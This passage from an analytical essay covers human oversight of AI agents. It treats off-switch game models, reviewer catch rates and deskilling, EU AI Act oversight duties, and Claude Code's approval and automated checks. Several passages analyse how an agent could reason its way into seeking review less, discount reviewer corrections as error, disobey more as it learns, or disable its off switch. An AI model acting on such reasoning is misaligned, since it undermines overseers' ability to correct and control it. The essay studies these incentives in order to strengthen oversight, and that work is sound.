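The same reasoning can use a catch rate. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and cannot tell in advance which ones. Each useful action adds 1 unit of value and each harmful one subtracts 20. The reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the useful actions, which loses 495 units.

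| Estimated catch rate | Harm avoided by asking | Useful work lost | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 495 | 1,305 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 495 | 705 |
| 20% | 400 | 495 | −95 |

An agent that followed this calculation would stop asking once it estimated that the catch rate was below about 25%. It would also stop if it became better at the job and only 20 of its actions were harmful, because even a reviewer who caught all 20 would prevent 400 units of harm while losing 499 units of useful work.

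If the agent stops asking, the reviewer may also become worse at judging its actions, because they get less practice. If the agent had put the reviewer's catch rate at 20% when it was really 40%, the lack of practice might lower the rate to 20% and make the estimate true.

This second step is an inference. The off-switch game has only one round, so nobody in it gains or loses practice, and the evidence on deskilling is mixed. An agent that asked less often might instead get more careful answers, since the Claude Code testers did worst after many requests. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how rarely the agent asks. A reviewer might stay alert with ten requests a day but be unable to judge a request that comes once a month.

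The agent could also misjudge the reviewer's reliability from the start. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational they are from behaviour without further assumptions. When a reviewer rejects an action that the agent rated highly, either the agent was wrong about the action or the reviewer made a mistake. An overconfident agent will tend to attribute the disagreement to reviewer error. It will then lower its estimate of the reviewer's reliability with each correction, and so ask for review less often when it most needs correction.

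### Objections to the model and extensions of it

Later work has changed several of the game's assumptions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives many orders and learns the person's preferences from them. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it obeys less as it learns, and the less rational the person is, the more it gains from disobeying in the long run.

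One of their results suggests a way to keep a low reliability estimate from reducing obedience. A robot can act on whichever preferences make the person's past orders most likely. Its actions then don't depend on how rational it thinks the person is, so a mistaken estimate does no harm. But this robot also becomes less obedient as it learns, and if it leaves out something the person cares about, it obeys less than it should.

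The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption in an example about deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

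| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The person makes no mistakes here, but they cannot see which code the assistant has. An operator who restored reviewers' full attention would still have to show them what they need to know. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the assistant has reason to ask less when the person is better informed.

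The original game also has no penalty for asking. Real requests take people's time, and any such penalty raises the minimum catch rate at which asking is worthwhile. Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, is that the robot can learn about its goal only from the person. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide alone.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of limited human rationality, that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or check. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks. In the general version, an agent can learn from rewards when to ask, without built-in doubt about its goal.

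Anthropic reports that its deployed agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. The company trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, which is different from assessing the user's reliability. The off-switch game therefore describes an incentive that future designs might create, rather than how Claude Code works.

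### What EU law says about automation bias

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, providers must design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the law calls automation bias. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

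Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. Awareness may also do little to raise the catch rate. In the Pakistani trial, physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. The requirement that AI systems be "effectively overseen" during use could support a demand for continued testing, but the article does not specify how to show that oversight is effective.

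*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance in its instructions, but the hospital or company using the system decides how many outputs each person must review per hour.

For remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces, the article usually requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person caught 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, only 16 of 100 wrong matches would get past both, compared with 40 if the same matches fooled both people. The second check therefore adds less protection if both people have come to trust the same system.

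These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, set these dates.

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A decline in reviewers' vigilance does not trigger that provision if the product stays the same.

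### Can the safety argument be repaired?

One reply is that people should check a better system less, because at some point their time is better spent elsewhere. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% prevented 40 harmful actions when the AI attempted 100, but it prevents only eight when the AI attempts 20. If the extra care takes one minute for each of 10,000 actions, that is about 167 hours of work, or about 4 hours per harmful action prevented in the first case and 21 in the second. Anthropic's own staff intervened less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

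This justifies less checking, but not the assumption that people still catch errors at the old rate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people who accept everything from an accurate system can perform well without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They will keep performing well only as long as the system stays accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between calculators and language models. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable across the many tasks people give them, and the skills at risk include the judgment needed to evaluate their answers.

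Alternatively, people may supervise as well as before but in a different way. Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they may pay more attention when they can see the purpose of the work. However, users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch harmful plans.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most individual approvals with an automated check. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps would not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11%.

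Human approval would have added very little to the automated check. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands the check missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have rejected about 16. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A safety argument that multiplied the two miss rates as if they were independent would have overstated the testers' contribution.

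The new arrangement also needs its own baseline. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so users will review a few unusual requests after a long period of reviewing almost none. They may be more alert because something has clearly gone wrong, or they may be out of practice. The 13.6% figure came from people who reviewed requests continuously, so it does not show which is more likely.

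The most direct fix is to drop the second premise and keep measuring. Suppose reviewers catch 180 of 200 seeded errors this quarter. The true catch rate is probably between about 85% and 93%, so a cautious operator would plan for 85%. If past tests suggest that the rate can fall by ten points between tests, the operator would plan for 75% and expect 25 of every 100 harmful actions to get through. The argument then requires only that the rate not fall by more than ten points between tests, which is a much weaker premise than no change at all. The tests must also cover the end of long sessions, since the Claude Code testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds within a single session.

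Human reliability becomes harder to measure as people review less. An operator gets no data on reliability from users who approve everything automatically, much as the deferral system built by Mou and colleagues gets none from the cases it handles itself. Sending these users seeded requests would provide data, but would bring back some of the interruptions that automatic approval was meant to remove.

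Repeated tests are least informative about new kinds of failure, because operators can seed only errors they have thought of. Operators could keep one kind of error out of all training and earlier tests, then seed it to see how reviewers handle something unfamiliar. Each kind of error can be used this way only once per reviewer.
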